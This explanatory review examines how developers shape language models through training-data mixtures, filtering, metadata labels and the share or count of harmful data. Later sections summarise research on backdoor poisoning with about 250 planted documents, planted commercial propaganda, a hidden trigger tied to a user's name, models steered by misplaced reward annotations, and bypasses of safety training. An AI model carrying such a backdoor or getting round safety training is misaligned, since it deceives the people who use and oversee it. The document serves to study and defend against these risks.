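# Controlling model behaviour through sub-distributions of training data: safety-critical topics and demographic coverage in pretraining

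## What is a sub-distribution of training data, and what would it mean to control a model through it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a corpus, which is all the text its developers train it on, and the contents of the corpus strongly influence what the model can do and how it tends to act. A sub-distribution is a portion of the corpus whose documents share a property, such as topic, source, language, dialect or the group they describe. Developers can try to shape a model by changing its sub-distributions, for instance by removing most of the documents about making pathogens or adding writing in a dialect that is rare on the web. They routinely make such adjustments to improve models at mathematics and code, but it is much less clear how far the same methods can control a model's dangerous knowledge,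 its honesty or its treatment of different groups of people.

### How a model learns from its corpus

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, define a generative model as a family of probability distributions, written p_θ, that training fits to the distribution of the data. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which modern models have between a billion and a trillion. The fitting works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token did come next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The sum of these penalties over a text, averaged over the corpus, is the loss:

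L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ]

Here x_t is the token at position t, and E is the average over texts drawn from the corpus. Gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of text, then moves on to the next batch. The loss falls whenever prediction improves, whether the text is true or false, and whether its instructions are safe, like a bread recipe, or dangerous, like a protocol for growing a virus.

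Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest, applies this loss to a huge general corpus and produces a base model, which is fluent and knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any task. The Allen Institute for AI, which has released the full training data for its Olmo 3 family of models, pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Midtraining comes next. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase on more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, with some general text still mixed in. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as its pretraining. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers (supervised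 fine-tuning) and then on scores for its own answers (reinforcement learning).

Amo Alonso and Pavone hold that a model acquires most of its general capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly elicits and formats them. If so, a developer who wants to change what a model knows should look first at the pretraining corpus. The stages overlap, however. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training.

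### The corpus as a mixture

Consider a corpus of 1,000 documents, of which 10 concern a dangerous subject, 5 are in a minority dialect and 985 are everything else. A training program that draws documents at random will pick the dangerous subject 1% of the time and the dialect 0.5% of the time. In general, a corpus with several portions has the distribution

p(x) = Σ_k w_k p_k(x), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_k = 1.

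The weight w_k is the share of portion k, and p_k(x) is the probability of drawing document x once the program has selected that portion. Each of the 10 dangerous documents has a probability of 1/10 within its portion and 0.01 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 in the whole corpus.

Because the loss is an average over the corpus, it splits in the same way, into L(θ) = Σ_k w_k L_k(θ), where L_k is the loss on portion k alone. The share w_k is thus the weight that training gives to errors on that portion. If the dialect's share is 0.5%, even a large improvement on it barely changes the total loss. All portions train the same parameters θ, so changing one portion's share can alter what the model does on text from another. Setting a share to zero removes one source of an ability, but the other portions may still teach it.

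Engineers usually call a portion a domain and the choice of weights data mixing. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), uses the same formula and distinguishes mixing from data selection, which keeps or discards single documents. According to the survey, researchers have put much more work into how to mix domains than into what a domain is. Most developers still split a corpus by source, although in one comparison in the survey, splitting it by topic gave a better model for the same training budget.

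Some documents cover several topics or fit no label cleanly, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Organize the Web*, which sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format. If one of the 5 dialect documents is also about the dangerous subject, a developer who deletes that subject also deletes a fifth of the dialect documents. Ettinger and colleagues used the same tool to divide Olmo 3's web text into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 tiers of quality. The resulting 480 subsets are fine-grained by the standards of the field, but a topic such as "Science, Math, and Technology" is still far too broad to isolate the making of pathogens, and neither topic nor quality tier records a document's dialect. A developer who wants to control the dangerous subject or the dialect has to build a classifier for it first.

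### What a developer can change

The most familiar way to control a model through a sub-distribution is to change its share of the training data, w_k. Developers lower the share by filtering, which removes the documents that a rule or classifier flags, and raise it by upsampling, which repeats documents or adds new ones. Because the shares must sum to 1, changing one changes at least one other. In the small corpus, deleting the 10 dangerous documents raises the dialect's share from 0.5% to 5/990, or about 0.505%. This change is trivial, but doubling the share of computer code in a real corpus considerably reduces the share of other data.

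Chen and colleagues' survey describes a common rule for giving scarce languages more weight, which raises every share to the power 1/T and then rescales. A larger T flattens the distribution. With T = 3.33, the value used for the multilingual model XLM-R, the dialect in the small corpus would rise from 0.5% to about 14%, but the dangerous subject would also rise, from 1% to about 17%, because the rule depends only on size.

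Upsampling is also limited by the amount of text available. In a training run of 1,000 draws, a 14% share for the dialect means showing each of its 5 documents 28 times, and heavy repetition makes models worse. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), who developed the mixing method for Olmo 3, therefore cap each portion's share at rN_k/R, where N_k is the amount of text available in the portion, R is the length of the run and r is the permitted number of repeats. With r = 4, a value they used in their experiments, the dialect's share can reach 4 × 5/1,000, or 2%, and a larger share requires new documents.

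A developer can also keep the share the same and change the content, p_k. The developer might replace the 10 dangerous documents with 10 that discuss the same subject without usable instructions. If the 5 dialect documents are all jokes that mock the dialect's speakers, the developer might replace them with letters and news reports written by speakers. The shares remain at 1% and 0.5%, but the model learns something quite different. Such rewriting is already common for other purposes. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic question-and-answer text derived from Reddit.

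Finally, a developer can keep all 1,000 documents and tag some of them, for example as hazardous, so that the model learns how tagged and untagged text differ. The developer can later use the tag to steer the model. This is called conditional training.

### What would count as control

Any change to a corpus will alter the model in some way, so control has to mean more than having an effect. Amo Alonso and Pavone informally describe controllable AI as AI that reliably shows specified acceptable behaviours and consistently avoids undesirable ones. For training data, this means four tests: the effect should go in the intended direction, be predictable in size, leave other behaviour unchanged, and survive later training.

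Whether changing the mixture directs a model's behaviour is a causal question. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the mixture as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the model's later performance as the outcome. If Y(a) is the outcome under mixture a, the effect of choosing a over an alternative a′ is the expected difference E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]. Training two models that differ only in the mixture would measure this cleanly, but doing so is rarely practical at full scale. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model on a single mixture took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. Most evidence about mixtures therefore comes from small models, and applying it to large ones requires the further assumption that the effects carry over.

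Research on prompting shows why predictable size and specificity need separate tests. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes miscalibration, where a model changes its output by the wrong amount, from side effects, where something else changes too. For example, reading difficulty and formality tend to go together in text, so a request to change one can also change the other. In some model families, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, larger or newer models showed less miscalibration, but side effects changed little. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts could bring language and image models to a desired output at all, and whether they could do so from any starting point. It found this kind of control "surprisingly fragile". Both papers studied instructions to a finished model and did not test changes to training data, but the distinction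 applies there too. A filter might remove exactly the intended amount of knowledge about pathogens and still damage the model's understanding of ordinary biology.

Olmo 3 provides direct evidence on specificity. Ettinger and colleagues shifted the web portion of the corpus towards science and software, then compared small models trained on the old and new mixtures. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The average improved by 0.056, while results worsened on 13 of 54 tasks, none by more than 0.035. This is a good result for a developer who cares about the average, but the tasks measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and question answering, so the comparison could not have detected a change in the model's honesty or in its treatment of dialect speakers.

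Survival matters because a base model still has to go through midtraining and post-training, and users of an openly released model can train it further. One reason to work on the pretraining corpus is that later fixes hold up poorly. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and that users can get around safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Changes to pretraining data may not last any longer, so their durability has to be tested too.

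Amo Alonso and Pavone raise a more basic objection to all control through training. Whether an answer is acceptable often depends on the user, the task and the setting, and no training procedure can list these in advance. They would add a mechanism that monitors and corrects the model while it runs. The objection is strong when the same answer could help one person and endanger another, such as a nurse and someone in crisis who both ask about lethal doses. It is weaker against removing knowledge that the developer wants no user to obtain, because the context doesn't matter in that case.

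### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose judging how well researchers understand training by three capabilities, each of which requires the ones before it. The first is prediction, or forecasting a property of a model from its training set-up before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is intervention, or noticing during a run that the model is developing undesirable properties and redirecting it, for instance by rebalancing the data mixture. The third is design, or choosing the desired properties first and then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. A developer who could only predict would know in advance how poorly a model will serve dialect speakers, while one who could design would set an acceptable level of service and then work out what corpus would produce it.

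Predicting a model's loss from its training mixture is now routine. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) aims to forecast loss on a chosen domain from the model's size, the number of training tokens and the share of each domain in the mixture, for images as well as text. With the *Olmix* method, developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a curve that relates the shares to performance, and pick the mixture with the best predicted performance. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the ranking of mixtures was nearly the same for models with 15 million parameters or more as for models with a billion, with a rank correlation above 0.89. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was 0.73.

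The method needs about three small runs per domain, so precise control over narrow subjects would quickly require many more runs. It takes 75 runs for 24 topics, but would take more than 1,400 if a developer treated each of Olmo 3's 480 subsets as a separate domain.

The forecasts are also limited in scope. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) models the loss accurately across mixtures of the domains in the training data, but leaves unseen domains and practical tasks to future work. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, a mixture that works well in one setting often fails in another, and the field has no accepted theory of what makes a mixture good. Biderman and colleagues report some success in forecasting scores on ability benchmarks, and describe early work on memorisation and social bias. They regard predicting biases, robustness and safety-relevant behaviour in general as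 unsolved, and no existing training method produces a chosen level of social bias.

One reason for the gap is that loss is an average over many tokens. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the overall loss curve was smooth even though particular skills improved suddenly. Similarly, a model that deceives its user once in ten thousand conversations may have almost the same loss as one that never does. Even if we could accurately forecast a model's loss on text in a dialect, we would not know whether it gives worse advice to people who write in that dialect.

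## How does control by labels on single documents work, and where does it stop?

A developer who cannot predict how a data mixture will affect a rare behaviour can instead use conditional training and label the places in the corpus where that behaviour occurs. Labels are fairly good at getting a model to produce one kind of text rather than another, but they only work for kinds of text that the corpus contains.

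### Marking text as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried control by labels on three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. Those that scored above a threshold were preceded by a special token meaning "good", and the rest by one meaning "bad". The model learned to predict the whole sequence, including these tokens. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the "good" token, and it produced text like the text that had followed that token in training.

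The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and the labels cut it to 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that. However, the same scorer assigned the labels and measured the result, so the figure shows how well the model learned what that scorer rates as toxic, including its mistakes.

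Korbak and colleagues argued for keeping the bad text because removing it makes a model less capable, and because a less varied corpus can make it less robust and amplify social biases. Their results support the first claim only in part. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text. They used distance from GPT-3's output as a rough measure of lost ability, and filtering did worst by that measure on personal information and code style. But it did better than labels on a test of writing working code.

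Starting early helped. On personal information, labels throughout pretraining brought the score to 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the model trained on the scorer's feedback for only the second half of the run and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. None of the models was safe against a determined user. Over ten rounds of prompts designed to provoke bad output, the scores kept rising with no sign of levelling off. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) applies the same labelling idea with harmfulness tags.

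### Labels that record where a text came from

A label can identify a document's source or subject as well as judge its content. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a code of this kind, such as one for Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the Reviews code.

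Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used labels that most web corpora already have. They put the domain name of each page, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without a label. With this method, MeCo, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. They had the resources for only one run per setting.

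The domain names also steered the model's behaviour. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came before each question, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's output less toxic.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score without steering did not change, so the gain in efficiency seems to come from grouping documents by source, whatever the label means. Steering does depend on the label's meaning, because an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to knowledge questions, and the model must have drawn on the words in the address.

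How finely the labels divide the corpus also matters. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels, such as full web addresses, let a model reach with 60 billion tokens the performance that otherwise took 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Labels have since been used to train *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model whose pretraining examples each began with their content type, language, domain and source.

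*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used artificial languages to show that training with labels can make a model worse at completing short, unlabelled sequences. Each sequence came from a grammar defined by five choices between rules, and some models saw labels naming those choices during training. The labels improved prediction only when the researchers also supplied them at test time. Given the first five symbols of an unlabelled sequence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time. A model that had seen three of the five labels did so 7% of the time, and one that had seen all five never did, although half of its training sequences had no labels. When the models were given 25 symbols, the difference disappeared. A model that receives the source as a label gets less practice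 at inferring it, which could lead to worse answers for a user who types a short question without a label.

### Taking the choice away from the context

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what a label does with one equation. Let f stand for the source of a text. A model without labels has to infer f from the context, meaning everything written so far, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

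p(x_t | context) = Σ_f p(x_t | context, f) · p(f | context)

The second factor is the model's estimate of which source it is continuing, and whoever writes the context controls that estimate. Their example is a corpus made of Wikipedia and Reddit. Suppose, for illustration, that "lol" has a probability of 0.0001 as the next token in Wikipedia text and 0.02 in Reddit text. After a neutral opening, the model assigns a probability of 90% to Wikipedia and 10% to Reddit, so the probability of "lol" is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.002. The user then adds three chatty sentences, each six times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The odds of Reddit rise from 1:9 to 216:9, a probability of 96%, and the probability of "lol" rises about ninefold, to 0.019.

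If the developer sets f to Wikipedia, the sum reduces to p(x_t | context, Wikipedia), which in this example is 0.0001 however chatty the user gets. This removes one of the two ways the context affects the output. The other remains in real text, where the probability still depends on the context even when f is fixed. For example, a Wikipedia article about internet slang will contain "lol".

In CTRL and MeCo, the label is text at the start of the prompt, so a user can write a competing label. Castillo and colleagues moved the labels into a separate encoder. The part of the network that generates text uses the encoder's output at every step but cannot change it.

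They also wanted to avoid deciding before training which labels would matter later, so they took their labels from a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern in text. Starting with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 model, they discarded unclear, very rare and very common ones, merged those with similar meanings, and kept the 844 groups that best covered the corpus. They labelled each segment of about 256 tokens with a sample of the groups present in it and a sample of those absent. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they also switched to the continuation of a different document, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and the labels more useful.

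The resulting models have 3 billion and 400 million parameters. The main test used 100 concepts, such as loans and mortgages, and ten unrelated questions for each. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how fluent it was. The table compares the 3-billion-parameter model at its strongest setting with three open models of similar size. Pythia is the closest match in training. The other two, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, while the labelled model was trained on about 500 billion, counting repeats.

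| Model and steering method | Concept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled model, labels | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, shifting its internal activity towards the concept | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow steering instructions | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 |
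| SmolLM3, instruction in the prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 |

With no steering, the labelled model scored 0.27, so the labels clearly work. But Pythia did better after fine-tuning on the same steered conversations that the labelled model saw in post-training, and the labelled model's lead over the prompted Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 is within the noise. The better argument for labels is that they generally held up best against prompts designed to undo the steering, though not against an attacker who could alter the model's internal activity.

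The smaller model allows a cleaner comparison, because Castillo and colleagues trained an ordinary model of about the same size on the same data. The labelled model reached a concept score of 1.51, while the ordinary model's best score with readable output was 0.93. But the labelled model answered only 23% of a set of easy science questions correctly, about what guessing would give, compared with 36% for the ordinary model. Castillo and colleagues attribute a smaller shortfall in their larger model to nearly ten passes over the same data. Repetition cannot explain the gap between the two small models, because both repeated the same data, so the method itself may reduce ability somewhat.

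### Labels that steer without anyone intending it

A developer can also create a steering label by accident. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions accurately annotated with "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When Jia and Wu then moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models fine-tuned without annotations.

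An ordinary test would miss this, because the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly on average with the annotations removed. The nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well as "Reward", so the effect did not depend on that particular word. It did depend on how reliable the annotations had been in training. On a set of science questions, a model followed a misplaced annotation 5% of the time if the annotations had been right half the time in training, and 95% if they had always been right. Telling two of the models to ignore the annotations made almost no difference.

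Jia and Wu suggest a simple audit that moves or removes each visible annotation while keeping the question and the correct answer fixed. They fine-tuned on at most 8,000 questions, so their experiments do not show that pretraining has the same effect. Gao and colleagues' results hint that it does, because Wikipedia's address also lowered the toxicity of their ordinary model, whose training text had no added addresses. Web pages are full of star ratings, site names and other incidental markers, and some of these probably steer models already.

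### What a label cannot supply

Suppose again that the 5 dialect documents in the corpus of 1,000 are all jokes mocking the dialect's speakers. With a dialect label, the developer can raise the chance of dialect output from 0.5% to 100%, but every output will then be a mocking joke. In the mixture formula, the label acts at the time of use as though the dialect's share w_k were 1, but it leaves the content p_k unchanged.

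Bayes' rule gives the general form:

p(x | f) = p(x) · p(f | x) / p(f)

The label multiplies the original probability of each text by a weight, so a text with zero probability stays at zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of formula for agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and then receive a request for a high score. The request raises the probability of the recorded actions that led to that score but does not improve the record. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that such requests yield the best possible behaviour only under stronger assumptions than older methods need.

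A label also doesn't improve how well the model learns the dialect. The dialect still contributed 0.5% of the loss during training, and the model had only 5 documents to learn it from.

Labels can sometimes work in combinations that the training data doesn't contain, because a trained model can produce text that appears nowhere in its corpus. Keskar and colleagues combined their code for a politics forum with a prompt in French and got a political post in French, although they found no example of that combination in the training data. Gao and colleagues' invented address also worked. Castillo and colleagues' proof about the ideal model covers only the pairs of context and label that occur in the training data, so for any other pair the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

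These successes, however, recombine material that was already in the training data. CTRL's corpus contained plenty of French, in Wikipedia and in translations, and plenty of politics. An example from Castillo and colleagues shows steering failing to correct a factual error. When their larger model was asked why Kobe beef is expensive and steered towards loans and mortgages, it compared the price to "the balance on a high-interest corporate loan", but it also placed the source of the beef, which comes from Japan, in Argentina. It made much the same mistake with the steering turned down almost to nothing, so the label had changed how the model described beef without changing the facts it had learned.

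Adding labels can make it possible to select text already in the corpus, but it can't make up for text that is missing. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared its own method with CTRL on seven topics and found no matching CTRL code for two of them, military matters and space. CTRL's corpus included a large collection of news, so it almost certainly covered both, and a richer set of labels like the 844 units would solve the problem. Keskar and colleagues also reported that their data for CTRL was probably unrepresentative of many linguistic communities, which no set of labels would fix. The bias test *BOLD* (2021) examined CTRL using three codes, which trace back to English Wikipedia and two Reddit forums. Someone who uses those codes to get a fairer description of a group can choose among three communities' ways of writing about it, but this doesn't help if all three neglect or misdescribe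 the group.

Labels can still help a badly represented group when some of the documents covering it are good. If one of the five dialect documents were a letter by a speaker, a label for sincere writing could favour it over the four jokes. The model would then have only that letter from which to learn how speakers of the dialect write when they are serious.

Dangerous subjects raise the opposite problem, because the developer may want some content to be absent. Labelling the 10 documents on making pathogens as hazardous leaves them in the training data. Korbak and colleagues wanted models to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. That aim is sensible for insults but not for a protocol that no user should be able to obtain, because the model still learns the protocol and is then safe only if nobody gets past the label. For both the dialect and the pathogens, the developer has to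 change the contents of the corpus.

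## How much data does it take to change behaviour, and does share or count matter?

A developer who wants to change a corpus needs to know how much to remove or add. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 10 of which concern making pathogens, and the developer adds 9,000 harmless ones. There are still 10 dangerous documents, but their share has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. This makes the model safer if its behaviour depends on the share. If its behaviour depends on the count, the extra documents don't help, and the developer has to find and delete the 10 dangerous ones.

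Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images, then tested 34 models trained on those collections. Performance on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency, so going from 100 to 1,000 images helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Within one collection, however, a concept with ten times the count also has ten times the share, so this early evidence could not separate the effect of count from the effect of share.

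### One image generator, seven corpora

Separating the effect of share from that of count requires corpora of different sizes. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on seven such corpora. They started with 7.94 million captioned images. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of these as unsafe, under categories such as violence, nudity and weapons. They varied the corpora by removing the flagged images, repeating them, or combining them with fewer safe ones. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to produce unsafe images.

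| Images in corpus | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000, with repeats | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, with repeats | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Friedrich and colleagues planned two comparisons from the start. With the share of unsafe images fixed at 1.2%, shrinking the corpus from 7.94 million images to 1 million removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images, but the rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed (20.6% and 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance). With the count fixed, the same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in the large corpus and 26.2% in the small one. The corpus of 100,000 images did worse than its share of unsafe images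 would suggest, which they attribute to its lack of variety.

They conclude that, at a fixed amount of training, the share of unsafe images matters and the count does not. The condition is important because every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million viewings, whatever the size of its corpus. Each unsafe image came up about 3 times in the corpus of 7.94 million and about 26 times in the corpus of 1 million. So when the comparison fixes the count, the number of different unsafe images stays the same, but the model sees each one about eight times as often in the smaller corpus.

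To check whether viewings explained the result, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on a 0.6% share for twice as long. Its rate was 18.4% after 100,000 steps and 18.8% after 200,000, although its unsafe viewings had doubled. This is good evidence that viewings alone do not drive the effect, but weaker evidence that share does. After 200,000 steps, this model had seen about as many unsafe images as the 1.2% model had after 100,000. The 1.2% model's rate on the same 4,000 prompts was 20.0%, and the difference between the two rates is not much larger than the sampling error.

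Differences of one or two percentage points between single runs are weak evidence. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the 0% and 1.2% conditions with five training runs each and got averages of 17.7% at 0% and 21.8% at 1.2%. That difference is solid, but individual measurements at 0% ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%.

The response also flattens quickly. Raising the share from 0% to 1.2% added about 4 points, and raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a dose–response curve of the kind used in pharmacology:

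q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here p is the unsafe share and q the rate of unsafe outputs, both in per cent. On this curve, q never exceeds about 27, and half of the increase occurs by p = 1.2, the unsafe share of the unfiltered corpus. But the curve has four free parameters and the seven corpora have only four different unsafe shares, so its shape between the measured points is uncertain.

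Nearly all of the effect came from adversarial prompts, where the rate of unsafe images rose from 18.3% with no unsafe training images to 29.2% at the highest share. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, each model produced only 5 to 15 unsafe images, or about 1%. With counts this small, the test could have missed even a doubling of the rate, but an ordinary user would rarely notice the difference.

The most common kind of unsafe training image did not have the largest effect on outputs. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images and nudity 27.9%, but including the unsafe 1.2% of training images raised weapon outputs by only 0.8 points and nudity outputs by 1.8 points. The other three classifiers gave different absolute rates from LlavaGuard but the same overall pattern.

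### What remains at zero

The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe outputs for 16.6% of prompts. Unsafe images that the classifier missed explain only a little of this. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers labelled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the corpus, the rate fell to 13.6%. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered real photographs had a rate of 23.1%, so the use of AI-generated images in the original training set was not the cause.

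Replacing the component that interprets prompts with SafeCLIP, which was trained to suppress unsafe meanings, helped more and lowered the rate at zero contamination to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the generator combines safe parts into unsafe images. For example, a model that can draw people and knives can probably draw a person threatening someone with a knife. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly.

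With no unsafe training data, 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe, about four-fifths of the 20.6% produced with 1.2% unsafe data. The 17-fold amplification they report compares the 20.6% with the 1.2%, so it includes outputs that would have occurred anyway. Nine-tenths of the prompts were also adversarial.

### A near-constant number of planted documents

Research on language models had found almost the opposite. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In their full-scale tests, the behaviour was writing gibberish. Planting 250 documents was enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but planting 100 was not.

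Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If share determined the effect, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Count also mattered more than share in fine-tuning, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

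### How both results can hold

Neither paper tested the other's kind of behaviour, so any reconciliation is an inference. The most plausible one is that behaviour depends on the share of the training data *in a given context*, which can differ enormously from the share of the whole corpus. Let x be a prompt and y a response. A model that fitted its corpus perfectly would assign the response a probability of

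p(y | x) = Σ_k w_k p_k(x) p_k(y | x) / Σ_k w_k p_k(x)

where w_k is again the share of portion k. A trigger appears only in the planted documents, so p_k(x) is zero for every other portion and the share cancels out. All 250 of the documents that contain the trigger lead to gibberish, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. The count still matters, because a real model needs enough examples to learn the pattern at all.

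An image prompt usually has competition. Suppose a caption is r times as common among unsafe images as among safe ones, and that w is the unsafe share of the corpus. The unsafe fraction of the images with that caption is then

rw / (rw + 1 − w)

With r = 40, a value chosen for illustration, this comes to 33% at a share of 1.2%, 68% at 5% and 81% at 9.6%. The increase flattens much as it does in Friedrich and colleagues' results. As r grows, the corpus-wide share matters less, and a trigger is the extreme case in which it doesn't matter at all. The formula is incomplete, because it predicts no unsafe outputs at zero contamination.

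The two experiments also differed in how long the models trained. Souly and colleagues trained larger models for longer on more text, so models of every size processed a fixed count of planted documents the same number of times. Friedrich and colleagues kept the run length the same, so for the same count, a model trained on the smaller corpus processed the planted documents more times.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which studies a planted opinion with no trigger. They mixed text favouring one company over a rival into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The smallest model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens (0.01% of its data), and a model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 280,000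 (0.001%). Preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 points in the larger one, although the planted shares differed tenfold.

The shifts match less well in other pairs. In one, with roughly 600,000 and 520,000 planted tokens, the model with the larger share shifted by 16.0 points and the other by 11.2. Model size also varies within every pair, so the results don't isolate the effect of count. But they suggest that count can matter for an opinion as well as for a backdoor, perhaps because ordinary web text seldom compares the two companies and so contains little to counter the planted text.

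Adding clean data can even make an unwanted behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model with 8 billion parameters to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists alone, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. Next, they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, which reduced the share of lists written under that instruction from 100% to less than 5%. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael.

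Clarke and colleagues argue that the added lists let the model learn that German goes with the name, not with listing numbers. General instruction data, which provides no such contrast, had no effect when it replaced the clean lists. Their language experiments used fine-tuning on small models, not pretraining, but they are enough to refute any general rule that diluting bad data makes it safer.

### Where share matters for text as well

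Damage to general quality behaves differently from a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data without any trigger and measured the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on clean text. The increase was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share. C and a changed with the model's size and the length of training, so a share that is tolerable for one model may not be for another. The corrupted text competes with clean text in every context, so the account above would predict that the damage depends on share. However, their comparisons hold the length of training fixed, so the count rises with the share.

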